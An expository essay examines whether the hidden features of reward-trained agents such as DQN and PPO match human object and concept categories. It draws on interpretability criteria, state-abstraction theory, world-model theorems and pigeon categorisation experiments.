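# Do the Features Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn Match Human Object and Concept Categories?

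## What it would mean for an agent's features to match human concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. After acting, the agent receives a number as its reward but isn't told which action was right. A learning algorithm then makes actions with better results more likely. Most such agents now contain an artificial neural network, which turns what the agent observes into a choice of action through several layers of simple units. The activity of the middle or "hidden" layers tracks various properties of the input, called features, which nobody chooses in advance.

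People also sort what they see, so a person watching a video game sees a ball, a wall or an enemy. A concept is a way of grouping things or situations that a person can name, apply to new cases and reason with. Researchers don't yet know how closely the features of a reward-trained network match such concepts. The question matters to anyone who has to instruct such an agent or check its work. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before anyone can attempt to align their values.

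### Learning Pong from reward

Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, is simple enough to show all the parts. The agent moves the right-hand paddle up or down, an opponent moves the left-hand one, and a player scores when the other side fails to return the ball. Researchers usually report the agent's points minus the opponent's, which gives a score between −21 and +21. (These rules are as *Memento 3* (2026) gives them, for a recent agent that learns the game by revising a rulebook. The agents that matter for now have no rulebook.)

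The *state* is the agent's current situation, which here means where the ball and paddles are and which way the ball is moving. The agent sees this only as pixels from a few successive frames, since a single frame does not show the ball's direction. Its *actions* are moving up, moving down and staying put. The *reward* is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

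Reward of this sort is rare. A player that moves at random needs about 2,230 steps on average to win a point, according to *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), because only a shot off the edge of the paddle is likely to get past the opponent. The agent therefore needs some way to tell a promising position from a bad one long before the point is over. That is the job of *value*, the total future reward the agent expects from a state under its policy, with later reward discounted:

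V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here E stands for the average over the ways play might go, r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives fifty steps later counts for about 0.6 of a point.

The classic agent of this type is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes DQN as the first deep reinforcement learning method to solve many Atari games, and notes that later agents reached superhuman scores on all of them. DQN is now a historical system, but it is still the clearest example of a network that learns from pixels and score alone.

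DQN estimates a separate value for each action. In one Pong rally, its estimate for every action was around 0.7 while the ball was approaching. A moment later, with the paddle still out of line with the ball, the value of "up" stayed high while that of "down" dropped to −0.9, because moving down would have made the agent miss the ball and lose the point. After the agent hit the ball and the ball reached the left edge of the screen, all the values were close to 1, the reward for the point it was about to win.

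To learn these numbers, the algorithm compares the estimate for the action the agent took with the reward r that followed plus γ times the best estimate in the new state. It then slightly adjusts the connections in every layer to shrink the difference. After millions of such corrections, the hidden layers carry whatever helps to predict future points. This procedure includes no concept of a ball, so if the network ends up with something like ours, that is because tracking the ball helped it predict points.

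### Concepts as tools for getting reward

Kaj Sotala, a researcher then affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that concepts can be thought of as tools for getting reward in a series of forum posts, *Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015). A creature or program that learns from reward needs to know which situations it can treat alike, and concepts let it group those situations together. He put the core argument more formally in a workshop paper a year later.

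*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a formal version. Suppose some action in state s₁ brings a reward, and some action in each of the states s₂ to s₅ leads to s₁. The learner should then develop a common concept for being in any of s₂ to s₅, and treat it as closer to the concept of s₁ than to the concept of a state many moves away. The values of the states fit this grouping. If the reward is 1 and there is nothing else to gain, s₁ is worth 1 and each of s₂ to s₅ is worth the discount factor γ, however little the four look alike. If γ is 0.9, each of the four is worth 0.9, while a state ten steps from s₁ is worth about 0.35.

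This is an argument about what a sensible learner would do, not a mathematical necessity, because a network can give the same output for two quite different patterns of activity. An agent also has to keep track of more than value. A ball heading for the top of the screen and a ball heading for the bottom may be equally promising, but the paddle has to go to different places. So Sotala needed evidence that real agents organise their states in this way, and he found it in a figure Mnih and colleagues had published with DQN.

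The figure maps DQN's representations of the game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending rows of alien ships. Each dot is one moment of play. The researchers recorded the activity of the network's last hidden layer at each moment and positioned the dots with t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges complicated patterns in two dimensions so that similar ones mostly end up near each other. They coloured each dot by the value the network predicted, from blue for low to red for high. States of similar value lay close together, even some that looked quite different on the screen, while some states that looked alike but differed in value lay far apart. A nearly cleared screen looks nothing like a full one, but the network might value them similarly because clearing the screen brings a fresh wave of ships, so points are likely soon in both cases. Sotala concluded that the agent had learned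 "a primitive concept space".

The last layer does seem to sort states partly by value. Saying that the network has concepts is a stronger claim, and it relies on Sotala's loose definition of a concept as a point or region in a space of representations, with higher-level concepts built at least partly from lower-level ones. Any network with orderly activity has concepts in that sense. Another version of the map combined two hours of DQN's play with half an hour of a person's play, and the two sets of dots overlapped. Every dot shows the network's response, so the overlap is evidence that DQN's representations carry over to positions a human player reaches, but it is not evidence of how the human saw those positions.

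Readers of Sotala's posts disagreed about the map. One doubted that the agent had anything like the concepts of a ship, a shield or a bullet, and pointed out that people would adapt quickly if the game were turned upside down. Another was willing to bet that one could find the player's position and the enemy's height in the activity of a large enough network.

One objection to the premise is that people form many concepts with no reward in view. Sotala himself noted that children come to distinguish the height of a liquid from its volume apparently as part of growing up, and that curiosity drives people to find patterns for their own sake. He added that curiosity is itself a kind of reward, which makes it a less clear counterexample. A commenter argued that much of concept formation is simply association between neurons that are active together, so rewards to the whole person explain only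 some of it. People also use the concepts they have for many purposes. The philosopher Shea, in *Concept-metacognition*, lists categorisation, learning, induction and planning action, and a concept used for all of these will not be tailored to a single reward.

Sotala had opened his series with a different idea, that a given task and kind of data may have one best organisation, which any good learner will find. If so, people and machines might arrive at similar concepts by different routes. In the discussion under that post, Sotala granted that this conclusion requires two more assumptions. The first is that the same organisation is best for brain cells and for digital computers, which he thought unlikely to be literally true. The second is that the human brain has come close to that organisation, which he found plausible for combining sight and touch but much less so for abstract mathematics.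 A commenter responded to his doubt about the first assumption by pointing out that the first stage of the brain's visual cortex and the first layer of many image-recognition networks both come to respond to edges at particular angles.

These two ideas lead to different predictions about a reward-trained agent. If the structure of the data mostly determines its features, they should look familiar to people, but if reward mostly determines them, the agent will draw the distinctions that earn points and may well ignore others, including some that are obvious to people. (Sotala used the reward view mainly to suggest how an AI's values could survive a change in its concepts.) Testing either prediction requires a clear definition of a match.

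### Four senses of "match"

The readers who argued over whether DQN had the concept of a ship were partly using one word for different things. At least four are worth keeping apart:

1. **Readout.** An observer can predict the concept from the network's activity. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model trained for the purpose.
2. **Use.** The agent's behaviour depends on that information.
3. **Coverage.** The agent's feature picks out the same cases as the human concept, unfamiliar cases included.
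4. **Geometry.** Across many situations, the agent and people have the same overall pattern of similarities: the pairs that are alike for one are alike for the other.

The ideas of readout and use have a background in philosophy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, draw on it for three conditions that an internal state must meet to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use a similar standard that requires reliable decoding and a causal effect on behaviour.

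Pong shows why readout alone is not enough. The built-in opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so their heights are correlated. If a network registered only the opponent's paddle, a probe trained to report the ball's height from the network's activity would still do quite well. If a network registered both heights but used only the paddle's to choose its moves, the probe would correctly show that the network contains the ball's height, but that information would not explain how the network plays. Such cases are plausible, since Blüml and colleagues report that trained Pong agents do use the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is.

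Testing whether an agent uses a concept requires changing its activations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a practical criterion, which is that removing the information from the activations should reduce performance on the task. A sharper test inserts false information. If the ball is low and an experimenter overwrites the relevant activity with the pattern for "high", an agent that steers by the ball should move its paddle up and miss. A probe can also fail to find a concept that the agent does use. Most probes look for information laid out along straight lines in the space of activations, but Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the symbols in a clearly non-linear way.

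An agent can pass on readout and use but still fail on coverage. For example, an agent might track the ball and steer by it, but lose it when the ball turns from white to red. To a person, a red ball is still a ball. We could say that the agent has the concept "ball" and makes a mistake about red ones, or that it has the concept "white ball" and makes no mistake. Geiger and colleagues describe a general form of this puzzle. Any network that almost follows a simple rule also perfectly follows a more complicated rule that includes the exceptions. They suggest that the simpler description may still be better if it predicts more, or if the larger system treats the exceptions as errors and tends to correct them. For someone who has to rely on the agent, the choice of description matters less than the fact that the paddle misses the red ball.

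Coverage also has to be judged over a stated range of situations. The human concept of a ball includes footballs, ball bearings and a crumpled sheet of paper thrown at a bin, which no Pong agent's feature will cover. We can reasonably require the feature and the concept to agree across the situations the agent could meet, including those missing from its training.

Unlike the other criteria, geometry concerns how the agent's representations are arranged as a whole, rather than any single concept. The standard way to measure it is representational similarity analysis (RSA). A researcher shows the agent a set of game screens and calculates how similar its activity is for each pair, then does the same with people's judgements or brain activity and checks how well the two sets of similarities agree. In Pong, an agent might follow the ball perfectly, whatever its colour, while its activity mostly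 groups screens by how soon the next point will come. A person would be more likely to group them by where things are. That agent has the concept of a ball, for the purposes of Pong, but would still score poorly on geometry.

A good score can be just as misleading. Lampinen and colleagues describe small networks trained to identify two properties of their input, one simple and one complicated. The networks got both right on new examples, but in the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over half of the variation in activity and the complicated one for about 5%. When compared by RSA, networks trained on both properties looked very similar to those trained only on the simple one. Networks trained only on the complicated property did not look particularly similar to each other, although they had all learned the same task. So a human and an artificial Pong player could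 agree closely on which screens are alike because both respond strongly to something simple, such as which side of the net the ball is on, but differ on the angle of the shot, which decides the point.

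## Predicting which distinctions a reward will teach

Before recording any activations, a researcher can often work out which distinctions an agent needs to earn its reward and which it can ignore. The main tool is *state abstraction*, which means treating different states as the same when the difference doesn't matter for some purpose. Jong and Stone illustrate it with a football-playing program that chooses between passing, moving and shooting. Of nine facts about the game, the program uses only five: its own position and energy, and the positions of the goalkeeper, one teammate and one opponent. It ignores the score and the time, although a spectator would probably mention those first.

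*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) treats a neural network's hidden features as a state abstraction from which the remaining layers estimate value. The features should merge states that differ only in ways that don't matter, and there are at least three useful definitions of what "doesn't matter."

### Three definitions of sameness

All three assume a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action.

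The strictest definition is *bisimulation*. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group C of bisimilar states,

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′),

where the sums run over the states s′ in C. In words, each action brings the same reward in both states and is equally likely to lead to any given group. The definition refers to its own groups, which looks circular. One can find the groups by putting all the states together and then splitting any group whose members differ in their rewards or in where their actions lead, until there is nothing left to split. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a task that concerns the dishes in a room. Two views of the room count as the same if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, whatever the wallpaper looks like.

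An *MDP homomorphism* allows the actions to change names as well. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general framework for simplifying MDPs on this idea. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, use a version based on symmetry. It requires one map for states, gₛ, and another for actions, gₐ, such that

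P(s, a, s′) = P(gₛ(s), gₐ(a), gₛ(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(gₛ(s), gₐ(a)).

If Pong were perfectly symmetrical, flipping the screen vertically and swapping "up" with "down" would leave the game unchanged. A homomorphism would therefore treat a ball near the top and its mirror image near the bottom as the same situation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) points out that the definition of a homomorphism reduces to bisimulation if every action has to keep its own name.

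Under *policy equivalence*, two states are the same if the agent chooses the same action in both:

π(s) = π(t),

where π is the policy. In Pong this would group together all the moments when the paddle goes up, whether the agent is about to win the point or about to lose it.

### A world of four squares

Halvagal and colleagues show how the definitions differ using a two-by-two grid. The bottom-left square is s₁, the bottom-right is s₂, the top-left is s₃ and the top-right is s₄. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into a wall. It earns a reward for reaching s₄.

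Squares s₂ and s₃ are both one move from the goal, but bisimulation treats them as different states because the same action brings different rewards. Moving up from s₂ reaches the goal, while moving up from s₃ hits the wall.

Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from s₁ to s₄, and swapping "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", leaves the task unchanged. Moving up from s₂ becomes moving right from s₃, and both reach the goal. Moving left from s₂ becomes moving down from s₃, and both lead to s₁. The other two moves from each square hit a wall. The homomorphism therefore merges s₂ and s₃. A learner that treats every square and action separately has to estimate 16 values, but only eight of them are distinct after the merger.

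Policy equivalence groups the squares differently again. The best move is up from s₂ and right from s₃, so it separates those two squares. From s₁ both moves are equally good. If the agent happens to go up, policy equivalence groups s₁ with s₂, even though s₁ is twice as far from the goal.

A person could call s₂ and s₃ "one step away", call s₁ and s₂ "where to go up", or give all four squares different names, as on a map. An agent can therefore match one reasonable human category and miss another, and it isn't obvious in advance which of them its training will lead it to match.

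### One maze, two learning algorithms

Halvagal and colleagues tested this by training two agents in a maze modelled on one neuroscientists had used to study mice. Reaching the goal took six left-or-right decisions. The agents saw an overhead image of the maze, received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and had at most 200 steps to get there.

One agent used DQN, which learns values, and the other used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the policy directly and estimates values only to help it learn. The two networks had the same hidden layers, two convolutional and two fully connected, and differed only in their outputs. The researchers trained both until they solved the maze consistently, then recorded each network's activity in every state and measured how similar that activity was between pairs of states.

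DQN and PPO agents with the same task, the same input and nearly the same network architecture grouped the maze's states differently. In DQN's network, states that were equivalent under the maze's homomorphism had similar activity, while states that only shared a best action did not have especially similar activity. PPO's network showed the opposite pattern.

Some task-symmetric states also share a best action, so the researchers checked whether one result might be a by-product of the other. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% were task-symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Among the task-symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, which explains a slight similarity between same-action states in DQN. But only 5% of the same-action pairs were task-symmetric, so task symmetry can't account for PPO's result.

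DQN and PPO also differ in their training data, since DQN learns from a store of old games and PPO learns from its own recent play. To separate the effect of the data from that of the learning objective, the researchers trained a third algorithm, Deep SARSA, which learns values as DQN does but from recent play as PPO does. They trained it on a smaller maze with four decisions, with extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, and retrained DQN and PPO on the same maze. Deep SARSA grouped states by task symmetry, as DQN did, so the objective seems to matter more than the source of the data.

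Task-symmetric states in the maze always have the same value under the best policy, so DQN may have learned the symmetry itself or may have only placed states of similar value together, as Sotala thought it did in Space Invaders. Halvagal and colleagues explain the result by saying that learning values well, in this particular maze, produces the same structure as the homomorphism. Distinguishing these explanations would require a maze with many states that are equally valuable but not symmetrical.

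The results were less clear outside the maze. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, the researchers compared 500 random states with their mirror images. Only DQN represented mirrored states as more alike than random pairs, but both DQN and PPO strongly grouped states by action. In Pong, DQN's activity was only slightly more similar for mirrored screens than for random ones, and PPO grouped screens by action only near the end of its network. Mirroring captures only some of the symmetries in these games, so a weak effect is hard to interpret, but the Pong result is not enough to conclude that DQN learned that up and down are interchangeable.

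To test whether the difference affects what an agent can do next, Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong), replaced the output layer and trained them on another. DQN scored higher than an agent without the earlier training in five of the six pairings, though only barely in one of them, while PPO scored lower in five of six. The researchers conclude that features reflecting the symmetry of the environment transfer better. The evidence for this is weak, because there were only three runs per condition and all but one of DQN's gains were smaller than the standard deviation of the scores they were compared with. DQN's largest change was a loss in Pong, where it scored about 5.9 after training on Space Invaders and 11.8 without that training. The researchers attribute this loss to Space Invaders being symmetrical from left to right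 and Pong from top to bottom. But Breakout is also symmetrical from left to right, and training on it slightly improved DQN's Pong score. They acknowledge that the link between symmetry and transfer is so far only a correlation.

They also described a small version of the maze in text to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Positions that called for the same move produced similar activity in the model under every description they used. The activity clearly reflected the task's symmetry only when they drew the maze as a tree in text characters, not when they listed the same connections in random order. So a language model's groupings can depend on how the task is presented as well as on training.

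No theory yet predicts which grouping a given algorithm will produce. For now, anyone judging an agent should at least find out whether it learned mainly by estimating values or by adjusting its policy. An agent that learned mainly by adjusting its policy is unlikely to develop a strong feature for a human distinction that never changes the best move.

### Models that keep only what affects value

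Some agents also learn a model of their environment and use it to plan ahead. Whether this model contains the objects a person would imagine, such as the ball in the next few seconds of Pong, depends on what the model has to predict.

MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, is the standard example. Its model takes the current position and runs K steps into the future. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), training minimises the total error in three predictions:

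loss = Σₖ (policy error + value error + reward error), for k = 0, 1, …, K.

The training loss has no term that compares the model's predictions with the next screen, so the model's internal states can take any form that produces the right moves, values and rewards.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a precise account of what this leaves out. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to every state. A model can then calculate an updated value for each state:

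(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)],

which is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, when π chooses the action. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they always give the same answer. A value-equivalent model of Pong could leave out the colour of the ball and the score at the top of the screen. For a small enough set of policies it could leave out much more, because it would only have to be right about the situations those policies lead to.

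*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) provides some evidence that MuZero's model is limited in this way. It found that the model is poor at evaluating unseen policies. MuZero's search reduces the harm to the agent's play by favouring moves to which its policy already assigns high probability, where the model is more accurate. The limitation matters more to an overseer who wants to use the model to predict what would happen if the agent did something unusual.

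### Why an agent with many goals needs to know more

Theory so far suggests that reward-trained agents can manage with very little information about their environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate that, for a single reward, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions, if every possible environment is equally likely beforehand. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the same environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

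When an agent has to reach many different goals, a detail that is irrelevant to one goal may be decisive for another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that such an agent must have learned a model of how its environment works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the term "world model" as loose, but here it means an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, P(s, a, s′).

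The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen instructions. Suppose a robot's step forward sometimes fails on a slippery floor, and an observer wants to know how often it succeeds. The observer tells the robot to attempt the step 20 times and offers it two ways to satisfy the instruction. It can raise its left arm first and then succeed at most k times, or raise its right arm first and then succeed more than k times. A competent robot raises the arm that goes with the likelier outcome. By repeating the instruction with different values of k, the observer can find the point at which the robot switches arms without looking inside its network. If the robot switches at around k = 8, the step succeeds about 40% of the time.

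For an agent that can handle goals with up to n steps in sequence, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle goals of 51 steps must carry enough information to pin P down to within 0.1. At 201 steps this becomes 0.05. The bound is loose for rare events in relative terms: an agent can perform well by this standard and still be badly wrong about something that happens once in a thousand tries. Those are often the events that a safety engineer cares about most.

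The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must observe the state fully, have at least two actions, choose without randomness and do well on a large enough set of multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

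They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Later proofs have relaxed the assumptions. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and allows random choices and incomplete observations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) similarly extends the original theorem, but the goals still refer to the true state of the world. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent may be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

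Variety in the environment has a similar effect to variety in goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with one objective that has to keep making good decisions as its surroundings change. For example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all received some treatment, and has to assess their risks without retraining. To do this well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. They prove that an agent that copes with every local change to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its objective.

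"Every local change" is a demanding condition because it covers any change to a variable that is made independently of the other variables, as well as random mixtures of such changes. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. That excludes Pong, where moving the paddle changes what happens next. However, *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result to sequences of decisions in 2025. The model needs to include only what affects the objective, so it can still leave out details such as the wallpaper.

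### What the theorems leave open

These theorems don't establish that a capable agent's model of the world contains human concepts such as "ball" and "cup", even if the agent has to model a world that contains balls and cups.

Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices, using a list of states that the observer supplies. They show that the policy contains enough information to build a model over those states, but they say explicitly that they do not show how the agent uses that information. A Pong agent might store the height of the ball and the height of its paddle, or it might store the sum of the two heights and the difference between them. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so both support the same predictions and the same play. But only the first pair has a feature for the ball, and an engineer who changed the difference in the second would be changing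 something that people don't usually treat as a thing.

Nayebi proves that if two agents are close to optimal and store no more than they need, they must draw the same distinctions where decisions depend on them, "up to invertible recoding". They can still encode those distinctions differently, as the two Pong agents do. Real networks also often store more than they need. Going from shared information to shared concepts would take a further assumption, such as the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that most good learners arrive at the same high-level categories.

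The theorems also depend on which goals the agent has to reach. Nayebi observes that no such theorem can show that an agent must separate states that its goals never test. An agent with thousands of goals, all about moving boxes, may have an excellent model of boxes that doesn't represent who owns them.

### What to ask before testing an agent

Someone examining a particular agent can start with the variety of its training. Training on one game for one score puts little pressure on an agent to separate states beyond what that score requires. An agent that has pursued many multi-step goals, in environments that changed in relevant ways, should encode much more information about how those environments work. The number of tasks matters less than whether they require different distinctions. Training on a hundred versions of the same maze with different wallpaper teaches an agent to cope with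 new wallpaper, but not to track where objects such as dishes are.

It also helps to know whether the agent learned to predict its observations. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) classifies representations by what they can be used to predict. The least demanding kind can be used to predict future reward, and an agent can acquire it just by learning values. A richer kind can also be used to predict the agent's own next representation, and the richest can be used to predict the next observation. An agent trained to predict the next frame of Pong has to track the ball's colour if the colour varies, even if no point depends on it. Learning to predict observations therefore makes more human distinctions available to the agent, but it also adds a lot of detail that nobody needs, and the agent's choices may ignore most of it.

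An overseer who cares about a particular distinction can imagine two situations that differ only in that respect and ask whether the difference would have changed the agent's immediate or later rewards during training. If it would have, often enough to matter, an agent that performs well must respond to the difference somehow. If not, the theory allows the agent to treat the two situations as the same but doesn't require it to. A network may keep useless information because nothing in training removed it, so a probe could still find the distinction.

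Suppose a robot earns the same reward for every dish it washes, and its owner wants it to take special care of the antiques. If breaking a dish doesn't reduce its reward, the robot has no need to distinguish an antique teacup from a cheap mug. If breakages do reduce its reward, it will have to learn which dishes break easily, and may start handling the teacup carefully. It could still handle a pewter tankard from 1750 as roughly as a saucepan, because neither breaks easily, so the owner would be wrong to take its care with the teacup as a sign that it recognises antiques.

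## What animals trained by reward show about hidden categories

Psychologists have argued since 1964 over whether an animal that responds correctly to examples of a category recognises the category itself. That year, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published an experiment in which hungry pigeons got food for pecking a key when a photograph included a person, and nothing for pecking when it did not. The pigeons learned quickly, and they also responded correctly to photographs they had never seen.

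### Sorting new pictures

In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) extended the method to trees, water and one particular woman, whom a photographer followed from time to time for about a year. Each of the eleven pigeons worked on only one of the three. A daily session had 80 slides, about half of which showed the target. The researchers tried to make the task hard. The pictures of water ranged from the Atlantic seen from the air to small puddles, and many of the pictures without water showed something shiny, smooth or blue. The pictures without trees included a stick of celery and a vine climbing a wall.

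After about 75 sessions, the researchers ran ten sessions using only new pictures. They scored each bird by the probability that it pecked faster at a picture with the target than at one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average scores were about 0.85 for trees and 0.79 for both water and the woman, similar to those in training.

Pigeons have since learned many other distinctions, including cubist versus impressionist paintings and benign versus malignant breast tissue on microscope slides (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022, *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*). Pusch, Clark and colleagues call the test with new pictures the hallmark of category learning because it rules out memorisation. The test matters with pigeons because they can also learn to sort photographs that an experimenter has divided into groups at random.

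But new pictures usually come from the same source as the old ones. If the photographer tended to take pictures of people outdoors in good light, both sets will share that bias, and a pigeon that responds only to the light will pass the test. Herrnstein and colleagues matched the pictures with and without trees in every other respect "as far as we could tell", but no one can be sure that photographs of the real world are fully matched.

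D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys*, taught capuchins to choose slides with people in them. The monkeys did well on new slides, but they also tended to choose slides that had a patch of red but no people. The researchers found this cue by looking at which slides the monkeys got wrong, because the overall scores did not reveal it.

### The same score from different features

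Pigeons tend to peck at the part of a picture that matters to them, so a touchscreen can roughly record their attention. In *Digital embryos*, Pusch, Packheiser and colleagues (2022) used this method with two families of lumpy shapes that an algorithm had "evolved" from a common ancestor. Eight pigeons learned to tell the families apart using 20 shapes from each. They then scored 91.8% on those shapes and 91.4% on new ones.

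The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess a shape's family from where a bird had pecked it. This worked for seven of the eight birds, with accuracy between 64% and 82%. Each bird favoured different spots, with little overlap, so the pigeons probably reached nearly the same score by using different parts of the shapes.

The eighth bird pecked at the left side of every shape, regardless of its family, and still sorted them very well. It must have taken in information from places it didn't peck, so where a bird pecks doesn't reliably show what information it uses. An earlier experiment by Dittrich and colleagues, which the *Digital embryos* paper describes, offers stronger evidence that pigeons use the parts they peck. Pigeons sorting pictures with and without people mostly pecked at the heads, and they did worse when the experimenters removed the heads from the photographs.

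Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, built a task in which they knew every available cue. Each picture was a ring of five coloured discs. The colour of one disc always indicated the right category. In each picture, three of the other four discs also indicated the right category and one indicated the wrong one. A bird could categorise every picture correctly by watching the one reliable disc or by following the majority of the other four.

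All six pigeons reached 90% accuracy, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36. The researchers then set the cues against each other by combining the reliable disc of one category with discs mostly from the other. The birds followed the reliable disc 76% of the time on average, but they varied widely, which the training scores alone gave no reason to expect. One bird followed it 94% of the time and another 53%, which is close to chance. The slowest learner, which had never pecked at the reliable disc, followed it only 36% of the time.

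### How reward selects a feature

A theory by Fabian Soto and Edward Wasserman explains much of this. In *Mechanisms of object recognition* (2014), they describe each picture as activating some "elements" from a large common pool. Many pictures in a category activate the same few elements, while other elements are activated by only one or two pictures. Whenever the animal responds, the link between each active element and that response changes in proportion to the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward the animal got and the reward it expected.

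The standard form of this rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, is

Δw = α(r − Σw),

where w is the strength of an element's link, r is the reward, α is a learning rate and the sum covers all the elements active on that trial.

Take a much simplified case with two photographs of people. Each activates one element they share and one element of its own. All the links start at zero, the reward for pecking is 1 and α is 0.2. The first four trials go like this:

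| Trial | Photograph | Expected reward | Error | Shared link | First photograph's own link | Second photograph's own link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | First | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Second | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The shared link grows faster because it is updated on every trial. If training continues, its strength settles at 2/3 and that of each of the others at 1/3. With N photographs, the shared link settles at N/(N + 1), so after training on 40 photographs its strength is about 0.98, and a new photograph that activates the shared element will get almost a full response. After training on a single photograph, its strength would be only 0.5. Real pigeons likewise learn more slowly with more pictures but do better on new ones.

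Now suppose that all 40 photographs also contain a patch of red. The "person" and "red" elements are always active together, so their links get identical updates and each settles at about 0.49. A person without red then produces about half the normal response, and so does a patch of red without a person. The rule can give the person link more weight only if some examples separate the two elements. Unrewarded pictures containing red, for instance, would push the red link down and let the person link make up the difference.

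Soto and Wasserman tested the theory's less obvious predictions. In one experiment, pigeons first had to memorise the correct response to each picture, because pictures of the same kind of object required different responses. The researchers then dropped half of the pictures so that the rest formed proper categories. The birds already knew the correct responses, so they made few prediction errors and, according to the theory, had little left to learn from. They did worse on new pictures than birds that had trained only on the proper categories. People show the same effect. Two learners can therefore perform equally well on the same final set of training pictures but have learned different things because their earlier training differed.

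Deep Q-networks also learn from prediction errors. In Soto and Wasserman's theory, the elements are given and the error changes only their links to responses. A deep Q-network also uses the error to change its hidden layers, so reward helps create the elements as well as select among them.

### Boundaries that people find easy

Even without a misleading cue, animals and people may find different categories natural. In *Categorization*, Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016) review experiments with striped discs whose stripes vary in width and tilt. In a *rule-based* task, only one of these matters. For example, discs with narrow stripes belong to category A and those with wide stripes to category B, whatever their tilt. In an *information-integration* task, the boundary runs diagonally, so the learner has to combine width and tilt. The second task is the first rotated by 45 degrees, with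 the categories just as compact and far apart.

People learn the rule-based version much more easily than the information-integration version, and can say what the rule is. Macaques also learn the rule-based version more easily. In the first 600 trials of their second task, they got 90% right if the task was rule-based and 67% if it was information-integration. Pigeons, with eight birds in each group, learned the two versions equally fast and equally well.

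"Narrow stripes" is therefore a natural category for people, but for a pigeon it seems no more natural than a particular mixture of stripe width and tilt that no language has a word for. An observer who names the pigeon's category will probably pick the nearest simple rule, and will misclassify the striped discs that fall between that rule and the pigeon's actual boundary.

Smith and colleagues take the result as a sign that pigeons are poor at attending to one feature at a time. The experiment with coloured discs suggests that this conclusion is too strong, since half of the birds learned to ignore everything but the reliable disc. Castro and colleagues point out that their discs were separate objects, whereas a stripe's width and tilt are in the same place. What counts as a single feature for a pigeon may depend on how the picture is laid out.

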